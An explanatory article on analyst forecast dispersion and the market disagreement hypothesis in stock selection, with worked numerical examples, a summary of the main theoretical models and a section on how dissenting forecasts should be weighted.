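# Analyst disagreement as a signal for choosing stocks

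## Forecasts, consensus and the two claims about disagreement

Stock analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' profits and share prices. Several analysts usually cover the same company, and they seldom agree. Most investors look only at the average forecast, called the consensus. Since the 1970s, finance researchers have also studied the disagreement behind that average, hoping it helps predict which stocks will do better than others. Their work has produced two claims. The first is that stocks analysts disagree about tend to be overpriced and to earn less later. The second is that forecasts that depart from the consensus carry information that the average dilutes. People often confuse the two, though they can lead an investor to opposite trades on the same stock.

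### What analysts publish

Most of these forecasts come from sell-side analysts, who work for brokerage firms. *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, distinguishes them from buy-side analysts, who advise the fund managers that employ them, and independent analysts, who often sell their research by subscription.

A sell-side report normally contains a forecast of earnings per share, which is the company's profit divided by the number of its shares. It often adds a price target, the price at which the analyst expects the share to trade in about a year. In March 2026, price targets for the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US stocks, implied a rise of 28.9% over the next twelve months, according to *Earnings Insight* (2026), a weekly report from the financial data company FactSet. A sell-side report also carries a rating,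 in the simplest case buy, hold or sell. Firms use their own labels, such as "accumulate" or "outperform", and the US broker Charles Schwab (2026) warns its customers that these vary from firm to firm.

Analysts issue far more buy ratings than sell ratings. In *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies*, FactSet's earnings analyst, John Butters (2026), counted 12,840 ratings on S&P 500 stocks in June 2026, of which 59.4% were buys and 4.9% were sells. Some of that may be honest optimism, but the SEC guide lists reasons for suspicion. An analyst's employer may be selling new shares for the company or hoping to win that business, and favorable reports bring in trading commissions. US rules adopted in 2002 bar firms from tying an analyst's pay to particular investment banking deals, but they do not remove the wish to keep clients happy. An analyst with a negative view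 may prefer to publish nothing, in which case no database records it.

### How many forecasts become one number

The standard source for this research is I/B/E/S, the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System, which now belongs to the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG). It covers more than 22,000 companies and draws on over 18,000 analysts at some 950 firms, with US records going back to 1976, according to LSEG's *Broker Estimates*. The consensus is the simple mean or median of the current forecasts for one company. LSEG averages only recent estimates that share an accounting basis, according to its fact sheet *I/B/E/S Real-Time* (2024). Automated checks also flag forecasts that differ unusually from the others or from the analyst's previous figure, according to *I/B/E/S Estimates from Refinitiv*, a description of the service by the broker Fidelity. Presumably, forecasts far from the others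 are the most likely to be reviewed before they enter the mean.

The number of forecasts behind a consensus may be 30 for a large company and one or two for a small one, as the stock-screening site Stockopedia points out in *About our estimates data*.

Ratings go through a similar process. Each broker maps its own scale onto five points, from 1 for strong buy to 5 for sell, and I/B/E/S takes the arithmetic mean. A mean above 2.5 and up to 3.5 counts as a hold. Two strong buys and two sells therefore average 3.0, a consensus hold, although none of the four analysts recommends holding.

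Investors rely on the consensus partly because it is cheap to obtain and comparable across thousands of companies, and partly because averaging cancels some of the individual analysts' errors. It is also the benchmark for company results. Newspapers report profits as a "beat" or a "miss" against it, and share prices respond. In *Market Is Punishing Negative EPS Surprises More Than Average for Q1* (2026), Butters found that shares in companies that missed the mean estimate for the first quarter of 2026 fell by an average of 4.9% between two days before the announcement and two days after. For the third quarter the average fall was only 1.1%, compared with a five-year average of 3.1%, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026).

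The mean estimate tends to be lower than the earnings companies report. Over the past ten years, about 75% of S&P 500 companies have beaten it, and 84% of those that had reported for the first quarter of 2026 did so. Analysts usually cut their estimates as a quarter goes on, which makes them easier to beat by the time companies report.

Some services have stopped weighting all forecasts equally. LSEG sells SmartEstimates, which give more weight to recent forecasts and to analysts with good records (*IBES Smartestimates & Analytics*). LSEG says these predict earnings more accurately than the consensus does. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but people already pay for estimates weighted this way.

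### Dispersion

A mean does not show how far apart the forecasts lie. For that, researchers use dispersion. Diether, Malloy and Scherbina (2001), in *Differences of Opinion and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, define it as the standard deviation of analysts' earnings forecasts for one company, divided by the absolute value of their mean:

$$\text{dispersion} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the forecasts}}{|\text{mean of the forecasts}|}$$

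Dividing by the mean makes disagreement about a company that earns $2 a share comparable with disagreement about one that earns $20. Investor web pages, such as the furniture maker Herman Miller's *Earnings Estimates*, show nearly the same ratio as a percentage labeled "coefficient of variation".

Take five forecasts of $1.90, $1.95, $2.00, $2.05 and $2.10. Their mean is $2.00. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.025; dividing by four (one less than the number of forecasts) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.079. Dividing that by 2.00 gives a dispersion of about 0.04. Other sets of five forecasts give very different results:

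| Forecasts ($) | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90, 1.95, 2.00, 2.05, 2.10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 1.00, 1.50, 2.00, 2.50, 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 1.50, 1.75, 2.00, 2.25, 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2.00, 2.00, 2.00, 2.00, 3.00 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| −0.05, 0.00, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.58 |

An investor who sees only the consensus cannot tell the top two rows apart, even though dispersion is ten times as large in one as in the other.

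The row with four forecasts of $2.00 and one of $3.00 contains a dissenting forecast, which is a single forecast well away from the consensus. Papers also call such forecasts bold. The dissenting forecast raises the mean to $2.20 but leaves the median at $2.00, so a company that then reports $2.10 has missed the mean and beaten the median. Dispersion is 0.20, the same as for the evenly spread forecasts in the row above, which include no dissenting forecast. Dispersion measures how much the forecasts differ, but not which analysts differ or in which direction.

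The bottom row shows a weakness of the formula. Its forecasts are exactly as close together in cents as those in the top row, but the company barely makes a profit, and dividing by such a small mean inflates the result to 1.58. The ratio is undefined when the mean is zero, and Diether and colleagues put such stocks in their highest-dispersion group. They also tried dividing by the company's book equity per share, and report that this made no significant difference.

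Diether and colleagues also found a problem in the usual I/B/E/S files, which adjust old forecasts for later stock splits and then round them to the nearest cent. If a share later split ten for one, forecasts of 10 cents and 14 cents both become 1 cent, and the disagreement disappears. Companies tend to split their shares after the price has risen sharply, so these false zeros are concentrated among stocks that went on to do well. In the standard files, low dispersion therefore predicts high returns partly because the rounding reflects later price rises. Diether and colleagues used unadjusted records to avoid this.

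Even with clean data, dispersion is an imperfect measure of disagreement, meaning real differences of opinion among investors or analysts, because pessimists are missing and analysts may copy each other. *Experts' earning forecasts*, a 2004 study, found that the spread of forecasts was much smaller than the analysts' eventual errors in American, British and Japanese stocks. The study attributes this to herding, in which analysts move their published numbers toward those of their colleagues. That conclusion seems hasty, since analysts who all read the same company statements could agree closely and be wrong together without any copying. Either way, low dispersion does not mean that earnings are easy to predict.

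### How researchers test a signal

In this literature, a signal is any number used to rank stocks. The aim is cross-sectional return prediction, which means predicting which stocks will do better than others over the same period, not whether the whole market will rise or fall.

The usual test starts by sorting stocks by dispersion. Diether and colleagues include stocks with forecasts from at least two analysts and a price of at least $5. Each month, they rank these stocks by the previous month's dispersion, divide them into five equal groups, hold each group for one month and record its average return. They use the previous month's dispersion because a test must use only what an investor could have known when trading.

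A long-short portfolio buys the stocks that the signal ranks best and sells short those it ranks worst. Selling short means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. If low-dispersion stocks return 1.2% in a month and high-dispersion stocks return 0.5%, the portfolio earns 0.7%. If the whole market had done five percentage points worse, the returns would have been roughly −3.8% and −4.5%, and the difference would still be 0.7%.

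That difference may be a reward for something already familiar. Perhaps the portfolio happens to hold more small companies, which have at times earned more than large ones. So researchers regress its monthly return on the returns of standard risk factors:

$$R_{\text{long},t} - R_{\text{short},t} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{MKT}_t + s\,\text{SMB}_t + h\,\text{HML}_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here MKT is the return of the whole market above the risk-free interest rate, SMB is the return of small companies minus that of large ones, and HML is the return of stocks that are cheap relative to their book value minus that of expensive ones. A common extension adds momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning. The coefficients β, s and h measure how strongly the portfolio moves with each factor, and ε is noise. The intercept α is alpha, the part of the return that the factors do not explain. A positive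 alpha may mean that investors have mispriced the stocks, or that the factors leave out some risk. Alpha also does not account for the costs of trading and borrowing shares, which matter a good deal when the theory under test assumes that short selling is difficult.

Studies that use machine learning more often report the rank information coefficient, which is the rank correlation, across stocks, between a signal and the returns that follow. It runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a signal ranks five stocks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and their later returns rank them 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. The two orders look almost unrelated, and the coefficient is 0.1, which would be a strong result in this field. *MASS* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used up to 512 AI agents to pick Chinese stocks and reported coefficients of 0.065 to 0.082 across three groups of stocks, well above those of the methods it was compared with. Such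 a weak relation can still make money because an investor applies it to hundreds of stocks, month after month.

### Two claims, and where they part

Guo and colleagues also state the market disagreement hypothesis, and their version fairly represents how finance papers use the name. Under this hypothesis, a stock becomes overpriced and earns less later when optimists dominate trading in it and pessimists cannot easily sell it short. The argument goes back to the economist Edward Miller in 1977. The best-known evidence comes from Diether and colleagues, who found that high-dispersion US stocks later earned less than low-dispersion ones. Arbuzov, Bei and Shvets (2026) also call this the "overvaluation hypothesis" in *Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model*.

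MASS shows what the hypothesis looks like as a trading rule. Each type of agent picks the stocks it likes, and the system scores every stock as

$$\text{signal} = w\,m - (1-w)\,\sigma$$

where m is the average frequency with which the agent types choose the stock, σ is the standard deviation of that frequency across types, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Take two stocks with the same average of 0.5, one with σ of 0.1 and the other with 0.4. With w at one half they score 0.20 and 0.05. The rule prefers the stock that the agents agree about. Nothing in it rewards a dissenter for being right.

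The other claim, which might be called the information claim, concerns individual forecasts. A dissenter may know something that colleagues do not, in which case an equal-weighted mean gives the forecast too little weight. Or the dissenter may be careless or want attention, in which case the mean gives it too much. The dissenter's identity and record are therefore worth studying. The natural test is to check first whether reweighting the forecasts predicts earnings better, and then whether it helps predict returns. If four analysts forecast $2.00 and one forecasts $3.00, the consensus is $2.20, and giving the dissenter half the weight raises it to $2.50. If the company reports $2.80, the reweighted forecast misses by 30 cents and the plain mean by 60. If it reports $2.05, the reweighted forecast misses by 45 cents and the plain mean by 15. A better earnings forecast helps in choosing stocks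 only if the share price does not already reflect it.

A table of forecast means and standard deviations is enough to test the market disagreement hypothesis, but testing the information claim requires each analyst's forecasts, with dates and the analyst's name or code.

Suppose the market has priced the stock on the mean of $2.20. Under the market disagreement hypothesis, a dispersion of 0.20 is a reason to avoid the stock if most other stocks have less. Under the information claim, the advice depends on how reliable the dissenter is. If the analyst at $3.00 is usually right, earnings will probably exceed $2.20 and the stock is a buy, which is the opposite trade. If that analyst is usually wrong, the better estimate is $2.00, and the stock is one to avoid under both claims. If the dissenter is instead at $1.00, the mean is $1.80, and the information claim favors avoiding the stock when the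 dissenter is reliable and buying it when the dissenter is not.

The common summary of this research, "dissent beats consensus", mixes the two claims. Under the market disagreement hypothesis, the stocks that analysts agree about do better, so the summary is backwards. Using it for the information claim takes for granted that dissenters are right more often than the average, which the research has to establish. The word "consensus" adds to the confusion because it means agreement in everyday speech but only an average in finance, where even five analysts who disagree wildly have a consensus.

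## Theory: what disagreement does to a stock's price

The market disagreement hypothesis is only one view of how disagreement affects a stock's price. If two companies are alike except that investors disagree about one of them, economists have models in which the disputed stock later earns less than the other, the same, or more. It may earn less because optimists have bid it up too far. It may earn the same because traders know that pessimists are missing from the market and allow for it. It may earn more because disagreement is a form of risk and investors want a higher return for bearing it. Two different kinds of model predict lower returns, and only one involves mispricing. So the finding by Diether and colleagues that high-dispersion stocks earn less does not by itself show that the market misprices those stocks.

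### Miller's argument

Miller (1977) uses only supply and demand to explain how disagreement can raise a stock's price. Suppose 100 investors follow a company that has 20 shares, and each investor can hold one share and will pay up to their own estimate of its value. The 20 investors with the highest estimates get the shares, and the price settles at the 80th percentile of the estimates, where exactly 20 people still want to buy. If the estimates are spread evenly from $18 to $22, the price is $21.20. If they are spread evenly from $10 to $30, the price is $26, even though the mean estimate is $20 in both cases.

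If the share turns out to be worth $20, buyers lose about 6% in the first case and 23% in the second. This can happen without anyone being biased. The investors are right on average, but the price is too high because the 80 people with lower estimates can only stay away.

Short selling lets pessimists act on their view. When a pessimist borrows a share and sells it, the buyer owns the share, but the lender still counts it as an investment. In effect, the short sale creates an extra share for optimists to hold, so the price has to fall far enough to attract one more buyer.

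| Short sellers | Shares that buyers must hold | Price, estimates $18 to $22 | Price, estimates $10 to $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | $21.20 | $26.00 |
| 10 | 30 | $20.80 | $24.00 |
| 20 | 40 | $20.40 | $22.00 |
| 30 | 50 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 40 | 60 | $19.60 | $18.00 |

With 30 short sellers, the price returns to the mean, however widely opinions differ. With 40, disagreement lowers the price because of the rule that everyone trades exactly one share. Disagreement would also lower the price without short selling if the company had 60 shares, since the price would have to be low enough to attract investors down to the 40th percentile. Miller's result therefore requires that a minority of the potential investors can hold the whole company. That is usually true, as most people own only a handful of the thousands of stocks available.

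A fuller version lets investors choose how much to buy. Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, spread investors' estimates evenly between μ − κ and μ + κ, so that κ measures disagreement. Investors dislike risk, and when they all agree they hold the shares only at a discount d below the expected value μ. (The discount is γσ²Q: risk aversion times the variance of the payoff times the number of shares per investor.) If nobody can sell short, the price is

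$$p = \begin{cases} \mu - d & \text{if } \kappa < d \\ \mu + \kappa - 2\sqrt{\kappa d} & \text{if } \kappa \ge d \end{cases}$$

If everyone can sell short, the price is μ − d whatever the value of κ. A ban on short selling raises the price by (√κ − √d)² when κ is greater than d. With μ at $20 and d at $1, the overpricing is zero if κ is $1, $1 if κ is $4 and $4 if κ is $9. Mild disagreement causes no overpricing because even the most pessimistic investor wants to own a little of the stock at the going price, so the ban doesn't affect anyone.

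Outright bans are rare. More often short selling is merely expensive or awkward, and economists use the term short-sale constraint for any such obstacle. The most visible one is the fee for borrowing shares. Daniel, Klos and Rottke (2023), in *Optimists, pessimists and stock prices*, build that fee into the price. In their model passive investors own all of a company's shares and lend some of them for nothing. Once those run out, short sellers have to search for more, and the fee c rises above zero. Optimists expect a payoff of E_O, pessimists expect E_P, and the price is

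$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}(E_O + E_P) + \tfrac{1}{2}c$$

In one of their examples, there are 100 shares, 20 of them available to borrow, and the two groups expect payoffs of 130 and 70. Without a fee, the pessimists would borrow 30 shares. Because only 20 are available, the fee settles at about 14 and the price at about 107, which is 7 above the average opinion. If the groups had expected 120 and 80, the pessimists would have wanted exactly 20 shares, and the price would have been 100. A single dominant lender can increase the overpricing by holding shares back to raise the fee.

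In this model, disagreement overprices a stock only when the supply of cheap share loans has run out, which limits the use of dispersion as a warning. Daniel and colleagues therefore accept the later returns of high-dispersion stocks as a direct test of Miller only if the researcher also measures how hard the stocks are to borrow. High borrowing fees have become much more common. About 9% of US stocks cost more than 1% a year to borrow in 2000 and 2001, compared with 12% in 2010 and almost 50% in 2023. For companies worth less than $100 million, the average fee rose from around 2.5% in 2010 to over 30% in 2023.

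### When traders allow for the missing pessimists

Buyers in Miller's model fail to draw two conclusions that they could work out for themselves. Someone who wins an auction against people with different estimates should suspect that the winning estimate is too high, a problem known as the winner's curse. Buyers who know that short selling is difficult should also suspect that some bad news is missing from the price. Diamond and Verrecchia (1987), in *Constraints on Short-Selling and Asset Price Adjustment to Private Information*, model traders who draw both conclusions, and in their model short-sale constraints do not bias the price.

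They compare the stock market to a referendum that passes if yes votes outnumber no votes. If opponents can only abstain, the result favors the yes side, unless the organizers change the rule, for example by requiring a fixed number of yes votes. They argue that because everybody knows short selling is restricted, the market's rule will change too.

In their model a share will prove to be worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Some traders know which. Others know nothing and trade because they need cash or have some to invest. A dealer cannot tell the two apart and sets each price at the level that breaks even on average, given what the order reveals. In the numerical example, somebody wants to trade in half of all periods, half of the traders are informed, and half already own a share. The price starts at 0.50, and after one period there are these possibilities:

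| What the dealer sees | Probability, short selling free | Price afterward | Probability, short selling banned | Price afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A purchase | 1/4 | 0.75 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| A sale | 1/4 | 0.25 | 1/8 | 0.25 |
| No trade | 1/2 | 0.50 | 5/8 | 0.45 |
| Average | | 0.50 | | 0.50 |

The ban halves the number of sales, which on its own would raise the average price. But a period without trades is now mildly bad news, because a trader may know the share is worthless but have none to sell. The dealer therefore lowers the price to 0.45 after such a period, which keeps the average at 0.50.

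The ban still does harm because prices take longer to absorb private information, especially bad information, so more of the adjustment happens when the news becomes public. A milder constraint can have the opposite effect. If short sellers only have to wait for the sale proceeds, people who need cash drop out and informed traders remain. In the same example, a sale then lowers the price to about 0.17, because the seller probably has private information. Diamond and Verrecchia also conclude that an unexpected rise in the number of shares sold short is bad news for the stock.

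The dispute with Miller is about why people disagree. If they have different information, each should learn from what the others do. Scheinkman and Xiong review the no-trade theorems, which show that rational people who start from the same beliefs will not trade or create a bubble merely because their information differs. If people instead interpret the same facts differently and trust their own interpretation, optimists keep paying too much.

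Daniel and colleagues offer some evidence for stubbornness. One of them ran a game in which economics PhD students guessed the number of beans in a jar, saw one another's guesses and guessed again. Most kept to their own view. A classroom game is weak evidence about professional investors, but in a repeated survey of wealthy clients of the fund manager Vanguard, optimists also tended to stay optimists. The unbiased-price model also has a difficulty, because it lets dealers sell as many shares as buyers want, which Miller's pessimists cannot do.

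### Disagreement as risk

Many models predict that disagreement makes a stock too cheap, if anything. *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* (Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis, 2006) calls this the discount hypothesis and traces it to models by Hal Varian (1985) and Robert Merton (1987), among others. Short selling is free in these models, so pessimists can trade against optimists, and disagreement affects the price only through the risk that each side takes on.

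In Varian's version, investors bet against one another on future events. Suppose two investors are equally averse to risk, their aversion does not change as they get richer, and they can trade two claims that each pay $1 if some event happens. Both put the probability of event A at 10%. For event B, one says 4% and the other 16%, so the mean is also 10%. In equilibrium the prices are proportional to the geometric means of the probabilities, which are 10% for A and √(4% × 16%) = 8% for B, so the disputed claim costs a fifth less. The optimist buys B but stops early, because each extra dollar paid in that event is worth less to an investor who already stands to gain a lot from it. The pessimist sells. If both events really happen 10% of the time, buyers of B earn more on average than buyers of A.

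The effect of disagreement on a stock's price depends on investors' attitudes to risk. If investors have equal wealth and logarithmic utility, which makes them less risk-averse as they get richer, the price follows the ordinary mean of their beliefs and disagreement has no effect.

Merton argued that investors want extra return for a company's own risk because they buy mainly the stocks they know about and so hold too few to diversify that risk away. In standard theory they demand no such compensation, because they can spread their money over many companies. If analysts disagree most about companies with erratic earnings, Merton's argument implies that those companies' stocks should have higher returns. Barry and Brown (1985), whose work Doukas and colleagues group with Merton's, argued that investors cannot estimate returns with much confidence when a company discloses little, and that this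 also raises the return they require.

*Price of Analyst Disagreement* (2026) treats disagreement across the whole market as the risk, because investors can diversify away disagreement about a single stock but not a rise in disagreement about all stocks at once. Its measure is the spread in analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth, averaged across companies and weighted by company size. The paper lists nine earlier studies that found a positive relation between disagreement and returns, in theory or in data.

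Doukas and colleagues also have a complaint about measurement that affects every model here. Following a 1998 paper by Barron, Kim, Lim and Stevens, they split dispersion into two parts:

$$D = V(1 - \rho)$$

V is the analysts' uncertainty and ρ is the degree to which they share the same beliefs, which the researchers estimate from how far analysts' errors move together. Dispersion equals V(1 − ρ), so it is 0.2 for a company with V of 1.0 and ρ of 0.8, and also for one with V of 0.25 and ρ of 0.2. Analysts of the first company think alike about something very hard to predict, while analysts of the second hold different views. When Doukas and colleagues measure disagreement by 1 − ρ alone, more disagreement goes with higher returns, though they can compute this measure only after the earnings are known. If they are right, high dispersion may often reflect uncertainty more than disagreement,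 and uncertainty can lower returns for reasons unrelated to pessimists.

### Shares as options on an indebted company

Johnson (2004), in *Forecast Dispersion and the Cross Section of Expected Returns*, offers a model in which high-dispersion stocks earn less even without short-sale constraints or mistaken investors. The model relies on the fact that a company with debt pays its lenders first, so shareholders get whatever the assets are worth beyond the debt, or nothing if the assets fall short. They in effect hold a call option, the right to buy the assets by paying off the debt.

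A hypothetical company has assets worth 100 and a debt of 60 due at the end of the year. For simplicity, interest rates are zero and the shares are worth their average payoff. In one version, investors are fairly sure of the assets' year-end value, which will be 90 or 110 with equal chances. In the other, they are very unsure, and the value will be 20 or 180 with equal chances.

| | Little uncertainty | Great uncertainty |
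|---|---|---|
| Final value of the assets | 90 or 110 | 20 or 180 |
| Shareholders receive | 30 or 50 | 0 or 120 |
| Value of the shares | 40 | 60 |
| Value of the shares if both asset values are 1% lower | 39 | 59.1 |
| Change in the shares | −2.5% | −1.5% |

Uncertainty raises the value of the shares from 40 to 60, because shareholders keep all of the gain when things go well and leave lenders with part of the loss when they do not. It also makes the shares less sensitive to the general level of asset values. If a market slump lowers the value of the assets by 1%, the shares fall by 2.5% in the first company and 1.5% in the second. If investors require 5% a year above the risk-free rate for bearing the market risk in these assets, they will require 12.5% above it on the first company's shares but only 7.5% on the second's. The more uncertain company therefore has the lower expected return,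 even though both companies' shares are correctly priced.

The general formula for the expected excess return on the shares is

$$\pi \times \frac{\delta S}{P}$$

where π is the excess return on the assets (5% here), S is the value of the assets, P is the value of the shares, and δ is the change in P for each dollar of change in S. As uncertainty grows, P rises and the ratio falls. This works only if the added uncertainty concerns the company alone. Extra exposure to the whole economy would raise π.

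Dispersion enters through the measure of uncertainty. The variance that matters for the option is

$$\tilde\sigma^2 = \omega + \sigma_V^2 T$$

The second term, the yearly variance of the assets times the years until the debt is due, covers future changes in their value. The term ω is uncertainty about their value today, which nobody can observe directly. Analysts' estimates are noisy signals of that value, and Johnson treats dispersion as a stand-in for ω.

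He estimates that return falls by 2 to 8 percentage points a year for a company with assets of 100 and debt of 60 when the standard deviation of beliefs about asset value rises from 20% to 70%. His formula seems to give a smaller drop, about 2.7 points if the debt is due in one year and under 1 point if it is due in eight. A drop of 8 points would require debt of about 85. Diether and colleagues found a gap of around 0.8 points a month, or nearly 10 a year, between the groups of stocks with the most and least disagreement, so the option effect can probably explain the whole gap only among heavily indebted companies.

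Disagreement has no effect on a company without debt. Its shares are worth 100 in both columns of the example, and they fall by 1% when its assets fall by 1%. Johnson therefore predicts that dispersion lowers returns more as debt rises, and reports that it did so in US data from 1983 to 2001. Miller's argument does not imply that pattern, although indebted companies in trouble may also be costly to short, which would make the two explanations harder to tell apart.

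The weakest step in Johnson's argument is treating dispersion as a measure of uncertainty. Analysts could all forecast $2.00 while each is very unsure, or differ widely while each is confident. Johnson cites two studies of economic forecasters that found greater uncertainty when forecasts were more spread out. He advises caution, though, because those forecasters had no clients to please and the studies compared different periods, not different companies. He also accepts that his mechanism and Miller's may operate together.

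### Paying for the chance to resell

In the examples so far, investors buy once and wait for the payoff. Harrison and Kreps showed in 1978 that when investors can trade again, a price can exceed even the most optimistic valuation. Their argument, which Scheinkman and Xiong also set out, assumes that investors are indifferent to risk and cannot sell short.

Suppose news will arrive next year, and two groups of investors agree that it is equally likely to concern sales or costs. Group A thinks the share will be worth $24 after news about sales and $16 after news about costs. Group B thinks the reverse. Today each group values the share at $20 if it must hold the share to the end. But next year, whatever the news, one group will be willing to pay $24. With no discounting, an investor from either group should therefore pay $24 today. The extra $4 is the value of being able to sell to someone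 more optimistic. The stock is overpriced even though a survey of forecasts today would show no disagreement, since everyone's forecast is $20.

In Scheinkman and Xiong's model, each group has too much faith in a different source of information, so the more optimistic group keeps changing as news arrives. Shares change hands at each switch. If trading is cheap, volume becomes very large, and price and volume rise together. That fits the internet boom of the late 1990s, when internet stocks made up 6% of the US market's value and 20% of its trading volume.

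Investors who pay too much for stocks may eventually run out of money, but Scheinkman and Xiong describe a model in which moderately over-optimistic investors survive indefinitely. They take more risk than they realize, and that risk earns them enough on average to make up for their mistakes.

### Telling the models apart

Several models predict that disputed stocks earn less, so telling the models apart requires testing which disputed stocks do so, and when. In Miller's account, the price rises while disagreement grows, and investors lose money only when opinions converge or short selling becomes easier. A stock can therefore stay disputed for five years without doing badly if the borrowing fee doesn't change. In Johnson's account, the stock is not mispriced, so the lower return accrues gradually and should not cluster around earnings announcements.

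| Model | Later return on disputed stocks | Role of short-sale constraints | Role of company debt | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | Lower | Essential; the effect grows as short selling gets harder | None | Losses come when opinions converge or short selling becomes easier |
| Diamond and Verrecchia | No different on average | Slow the response to news, especially bad news | None | Larger price moves when private news becomes public |
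| Varian, Merton and other risk models | Higher | None needed | None | Gradual, for as long as investors bear the risk |
| Johnson | Lower | None needed | Essential; no effect without debt, and a stronger one with more | Gradual, with no cluster at announcements |
| Harrison and Kreps | Lower | Essential | None | Heavy trading while the price is high; losses when investors expect less disagreement in future |

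## Theory: when dissenting forecasts deserve more weight

Models such as Miller's and Johnson's explain how disagreement affects a share price regardless of which analyst is right, but the claim that disagreement carries information depends on who is right. An investor's potential gain from reweighting the forecasts depends mostly on how similar the analysts' mistakes are.

### Shared errors

Suppose n analysts forecast a company's earnings and none of them is biased, so that each analyst's errors average zero over many quarters. Let v be the average variance of their errors and c the average covariance between the errors of any two analysts, which is high when they tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic together. The error of the consensus is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Its variance therefore contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, all divided by n²:

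$$\text{error variance of the mean} = \frac{nv + n(n-1)c}{n^2} = \frac{v}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)c$$

Adding analysts shrinks v/n toward zero, but the other term approaches c. However many analysts follow the company, averaging cannot remove the error they share. If every analyst has an error variance of 1, c is simply the correlation between their errors, and the consensus has these error variances:

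| Number of analysts | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

Thirty analysts whose forecast errors have a correlation of 0.9 provide about as much information as 1.1 independent analysts. Clemen and Winkler (1986) attribute this kind of dependence among experts to shared information, and stock analysts share a lot of it because they read the same accounts and listen to the same managers.

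In *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998) derive the same formula and the split of dispersion that Doukas and colleagues use. Dispersion in this notation is v − c. If ten analysts each have an error variance of 1, a correlation of 0.9 gives forecasts with a variance of 0.1 and a consensus with an error variance of 0.91. At a correlation of 0.5, the forecasts are more spread out, with a variance of 0.5, but the consensus is better, with an error variance of 0.55. So when analysts are individually no less accurate, wider disagreement means a more accurate average. In practice, wide disagreement often comes with greater uncertainty, which makes the average less accurate.

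### One independent analyst

In a hypothetical group of ten analysts, nine have an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between their errors. The tenth has an error variance of 1.2, and its errors are uncorrelated with those of the other nine. The tenth analyst is the least accurate, and the consensus gives each analyst a weight of 0.10.

Averaging the nine barely helps, because their average still has an error variance of 1/9 + 8/9 × 0.9, or 0.911. An investor in effect has two independent estimates, one with an error variance of 0.911 and one with 1.2. The best weights on independent estimates are inversely proportional to their error variances, so the best weight on the tenth analyst is

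$$w = \frac{0.911}{0.911 + 1.2} \approx 0.43$$

Giving the tenth analyst's forecast a weight of 43% produces an error variance of 0.52, compared with 0.75 under equal weights. If the other nine analysts forecast $2.00 on average and the tenth forecasts $3.00, the consensus is $2.10 and the best forecast is $2.43.

The exact weight matters little, because nearly all the gain comes from treating the nine analysts as one opinion. Averaging their forecasts, and then averaging the result with the tenth analyst's forecast, gives an error variance of 0.53.

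The tenth analyst can be much less accurate than this and still deserve more than a tenth of the weight. The best weight falls to 0.10 only when the tenth analyst's error variance reaches 8.2 (nine times 0.911), making their typical error almost three times as large as anyone else's.

Independence is a strong assumption, however, and the advantage shrinks quickly without it. In the table below, the tenth analyst still has an error variance of 1.2, but that analyst's errors are now correlated with the average error of the other nine.

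| Correlation with the nine | Best weight on the tenth | Error variance, best weights | Error variance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | −0.13 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

At 0.8, reweighting barely improves the forecast. At 0.9, the best weight is negative because the tenth analyst mostly repeats the group's mistakes and adds some noise. The best forecast is slightly on the opposite side of the group's average from the tenth analyst's forecast.

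### Common information counted too often

There is another reason to think the consensus inefficient. Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, show that the mean puts too much weight on information all analysts have and too little on private information, which only one of them has. This does not support dissenters, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

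The model that Barron and colleagues use makes this easy to derive. All analysts start from the same common estimate of earnings, which has precision h. (Precision is the inverse of the error variance, so a precise estimate has a high h.) Each analyst also gets a private signal with precision s, and the errors in these signals are independent. The analyst's best forecast is the average of the two, weighted by precision:

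$$\text{forecast}_i = \frac{h \times \text{common estimate} + s \times \text{signal}_i}{h + s}$$

Every forecast puts weight h/(h + s) on the common estimate, and so does their mean. Someone who could see all n signals would give it a weight of only h/(h + ns), because they would have n pieces of private evidence and one common estimate. The mean gives it too much weight because it counts the common estimate n times, once in each forecast.

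Let h and s both be 1 and let there be ten analysts. The mean forecast puts a weight of 1/2 on the common estimate, whereas the best forecast puts 1/11. Suppose the common estimate is $2.00 and the mean forecast is $2.10. Since the mean lies halfway between the common estimate and the average signal, the average signal must be $2.20. The best forecast is (2.00 + 10 × 2.20)/11, or about $2.18. In general,

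$$\text{best forecast} = \text{mean} + \frac{(n-1)h}{h+ns}\,(\text{mean} - \text{common estimate})$$

and here the multiplier is 9/11. The common estimate is seldom visible. Kim and colleagues get around this by using the change in the mean, and show that adding some positive multiple of that change makes the forecast more precise. If all ten analysts forecast $2.00 before they learned anything privately, the mean has risen by 10 cents and the best forecast adds another 8.

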